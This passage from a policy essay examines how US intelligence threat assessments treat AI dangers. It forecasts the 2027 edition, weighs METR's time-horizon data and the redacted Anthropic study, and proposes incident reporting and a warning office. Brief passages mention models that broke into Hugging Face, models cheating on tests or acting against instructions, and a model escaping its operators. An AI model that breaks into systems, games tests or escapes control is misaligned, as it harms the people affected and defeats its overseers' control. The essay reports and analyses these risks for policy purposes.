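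Some evidence is already public. In early November METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, released a study suggesting that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models remain weaker at work that requires judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

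An intelligence analyst could report both findings in a paragraph. But the work goes on inside American companies, and no part of the assessment covers it. There is about an 80 percent chance that the 2027 edition will not describe automated research as a danger. It is more likely to mention the advantage for whichever country automates research first. A warning that faster progress leaves less time to respond would prove this prediction wrong. The name of Clayton's new group is a small reason to think such a warning could appear, since somebody in the White House is evidently thinking about superintelligence.

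### Scoring the 2027 edition

Three earlier cases cannot support precise figures, so the percentages in the table only distinguish likely outcomes from unlikely ones.

| Danger | Closest earlier case | Expected in the 2027 edition | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled hacking | Computer attacks | AI discussed in the cyber section (95 percent) | AI left out of that section again |
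| Help with biological weapons | Genome editing | A brief mention (60 percent) | Silence through 2029, or a heading without an incident |
| Military rivalry | Missile programs | China's AI program at some length (97 percent) | As much space for accidents as for leadership |
| Loss of control | Climate change, year-2000 problem | No heading of its own (90 percent) | A heading or a stated probability |
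| Automated AI research | None close | Not described as a danger (80 percent) | A warning about lost time to respond |

Some of these forecasts would not prove much by coming true. Anyone who followed the news in 2026 would expect the next assessment to say more about AI, even without knowing anything about Tenet or Blair. The earlier cases add a more specific prediction, that hacking will quickly become more prominent in the assessments while loss of control will not. If both get passages of similar length, this history was a poor basis for prediction.

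Other events could also spoil the test. The March 2026 hearing was largely about the war in Iran, as Sikorsky noted, and a new war could draw attention away from AI. The administration might publish the assessment very late or, despite the law, not at all.

### A yearly report and a four-month doubling

AI differs from the earlier dangers most obviously in speed. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software. At that rate, it grows roughly tenfold between one annual assessment and the next. Of the three earlier dangers, computer attacks had the shortest wait for a heading, five years from the 1991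 warning. Five years of growth at METR's rate would multiply the time horizon by about 100,000. This is not a forecast, but it shows how far AI could advance during even the shortest of the earlier delays.

METR's estimate of the doubling time is more robust than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, while a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

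A more serious objection is that test tasks are tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's chart with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks completed with an 80 percent success rate, the estimated length was 33 times what OpenAI's models could handle and 41 times what Google's could. If test performance and real-world ability both grew at METR's rate, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about five doublings, or a year and a half. Naam argues, however, that real-world ability is growing more slowly and the gap is widening.

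Even on Naam's figures, an annual report would have trouble keeping up. In 2026, officials were already using quicker channels for AI-enabled hacking. For fast-moving dangers, the annual assessment may come to record what the government has already recognized elsewhere. That would weaken any prediction based on the assessment's headings, especially for hacking. It would matter less for loss of control, because the agencies were no quicker to issue advisories on it than to write a section about it.

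### Evidence that belongs to somebody else

Private control of evidence is an old problem, since banks and telephone companies held much of the evidence about computer attacks. AI companies also hold the evidence about how fast the danger itself is growing. When METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company let METR's researchers see a good deal but could remove anything confidential from the published version. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other AI developers. That is a reasonable commercial concern, and perhaps a reasonable safety concern, but it leaves outsiders with a conclusion and little of the evidence for it. METR added that much of the removed evidence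 could be interpreted in several ways.

In June, Trump told the FBI and ODNI to build "deep, proactive" relationships with the leading AI companies, as DiMolfetta reported in *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). These relationships could help intelligence agencies recognize AI dangers sooner than they recognized earlier technological dangers. The public threat assessment could still be as thin as before, because companies that confide in an agency will expect it to keep the information private.

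### A danger the government wants to own

Unlike influenza or drought, AI is something the agencies want, and the same June memo pushed them to adopt it faster. The House intelligence bill combines more spending on AI with stronger oversight, according to Vance's *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* (2026). It would also create a chief AI officer for the intelligence community, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026).

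Computer attacks are again the useful precedent, because the NSA breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones. Threat assessments still listed the danger, but the NSA's double role encouraged officials to present it as something foreigners do. They will probably present AI the same way. An agency that relies on a model every day has little reason to dwell on the chance that the model will act against its instructions.

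A danger without a foreign adversary is also hard to assess with the usual formula for security risk. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) uses a common version, in which risk is threat multiplied by vulnerability and consequence. Threat covers the actors and their intentions and abilities. If an analyst sees no hostile actor and enters zero for threat, the risk is zero, however severe the consequence. But the paper argues that the boundary between threat and vulnerability can blur, because poor oversight of a powerful system is a vulnerability that may produce a threat where there was none.

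A change in the law could make it harder for threat assessments to cover AI dangers that originate in the United States. The bill in the Senate Intelligence Committee's report would limit the legal definition of "national intelligence" to foreign threats. Its purpose is to keep spy agencies out of Americans' lives, and there are good reasons for that. But the models that broke into Hugging Face were American, and under the new definition an analyst might need a foreign connection before writing about a similar case.

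The mention of human control in March 2026, before any disaster, looks like another break with the past, though a small one. Directors have often briefly mentioned new dangers in advance, as James Woolsey did with information warfare. The larger steps came later, usually after some harm or because one official insisted on them.

### Should AI be a security matter at all?

When a government recognizes a danger as a security threat, it spends more and acts faster. The United States started a large AIDS program a few years after the White House named the disease a security threat. The export order of June 2026 took effect within hours, which no ordinary regulator could have managed. Companies can also share secrets with security-cleared agencies that they would never publish, including methods for breaking codes.

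Secrecy also does damage, as when it left the CIA's climate center with few defenders. The administration's rules for testing frontier models were still unpublished in November 2026, which made it hard for companies to comply with them. Keeping the standard for banning a model secret mainly protects the officials who apply it, whereas keeping a weakness in encryption secret protects people for a while.

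Racing is a larger worry. If officials define the danger as China getting ahead, the obvious remedy is to go faster, which leaves less time to find out whether the models are safe. Those who favor the race reply that if the United States slowed down, a less careful government would take the lead. That may be right about hacking and weapons. The argument is much weaker for loss of control, because a model that escapes its operators is dangerous whichever country built it.

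A danger labeled a security threat can still be dropped from the assessment. Climate change and disease both lost their sections in 2025. AI could lose its place too if one party adopts its dangers as a cause. So far, both parties are divided over those dangers, and so is the Trump administration, where David Sacks and other technology leaders helped weaken the June order.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, would shift effort toward a broad set of defenses, and they call societal resilience "the most neglected component today". They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organizational change will limit how fast it transforms society. They also expect highly capable models to stay widely available, so keeping AI out of the wrong hands cannot be the main defense. They take the automation of AI research seriously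 and plan regular tests of it. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents had produced.

Resilience has a practical advantage over recognition because it does not depend on identifying the enemy. A hospital that has replaced its old computers is safer from a Chinese spy, a criminal and a model that is trying to cheat on a test. It also survives a change of director. But the government has neglected resilience in the past for the very reason that it has no enemy, as the empty mask stockpile showed. It may also fail against a system that can find new weaknesses faster than people can repair them. The Federation of American Scientists supports resilience but adds that it "should not excuse preventable upstream risks". (The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, paid for the federation's work.)

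The best arrangement probably differs by danger. Security agencies already handle hacking and biological weapons, and they have the staff and classified information to do so. For loss of control, those agencies could supply evidence and estimates while civilian bodies test the models and write the rules. The UK AI Security Institute, a civilian body, published an embarrassing account of its own test in October, which an intelligence agency would be very unlikely to do.

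### Remedies and the failures they would address

Incident reporting would do the most good. It addresses the kind of silence that banks and telephone companies kept about computer attacks. A useful rule for AI would require developers to report near misses and unauthorized actions by their own models within days. The reports should go to a civilian office, since companies in the 1990s feared that telling the FBI would lead to a public trial. The rule could handle trade secrets the way METR's terms with Anthropic did. Anthropic could redact material, but METR could disclose the redactions and say whether the missing material mattered to the findings.

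The Senate bill would instead set up a three-year pilot in which the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center helps share threat information with AI developers. That could help companies keep out spies, but the bill would not require a company to report that its model had broken into someone else's computers.

A dedicated National Intelligence Estimate on AI would address vagueness. The Senate Intelligence Committee's bill has eleven sections on AI, but none orders such an estimate. Congress ordered its estimate on pandemics in December 2020, when hundreds of thousands of Americans had already died of COVID-19. An estimate on loss of control and automated research could make judgments as specific as ODNI's 2026 judgment that China's leaders had no current plan to invade Taiwan in 2027. Such judgments are useful because events can prove them wrong. Congress should ask for a public version,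 because the 2008 climate assessment stayed secret even though its analysts had relied on public sources. Congress would also have to let the estimate cover American models, or the analysts might cover only China's.

A standing AI warning office would address the problem disease analysts faced in January 2020, when they understood the subject but had little access to the White House. It could also restore some of the long-range work that ended with *Global Trends*. The precedents suggest that Congress may not create such an office until after a disaster. It created ODNI and the National Counterterrorism Center after September 11, as the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026) notes. Congress can act earlier when it has an enemy in mind, since the Senate bill would create a warning task force for a Chinese attack on Taiwan. The same bill would abolish several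 other offices and councils, so a new office would need its own legal protection. It would also need some independence from Clayton, who might not welcome warnings about a policy he runs. Richard Betts's objection also applies, because an office that exists to warn will be tempted to warn all the time. Publishing its forecasts and later scoring them would help discourage excessive warnings.

Congress has put only one of these remedies into law so far, the Pentagon's committee on future AI. The defense act for 2026 ordered a steering committee of senior officials to study systems more advanced than today's, including artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work. This addresses the short horizon of the annual assessment. But the Pentagon is a customer for such systems, and its officials will naturally ask what the technology can do for the American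 and Chinese militaries. The law also ends the committee in December 2027. Its report to Congress is due on 31 January 2027, the day before the annual threat assessment is due.
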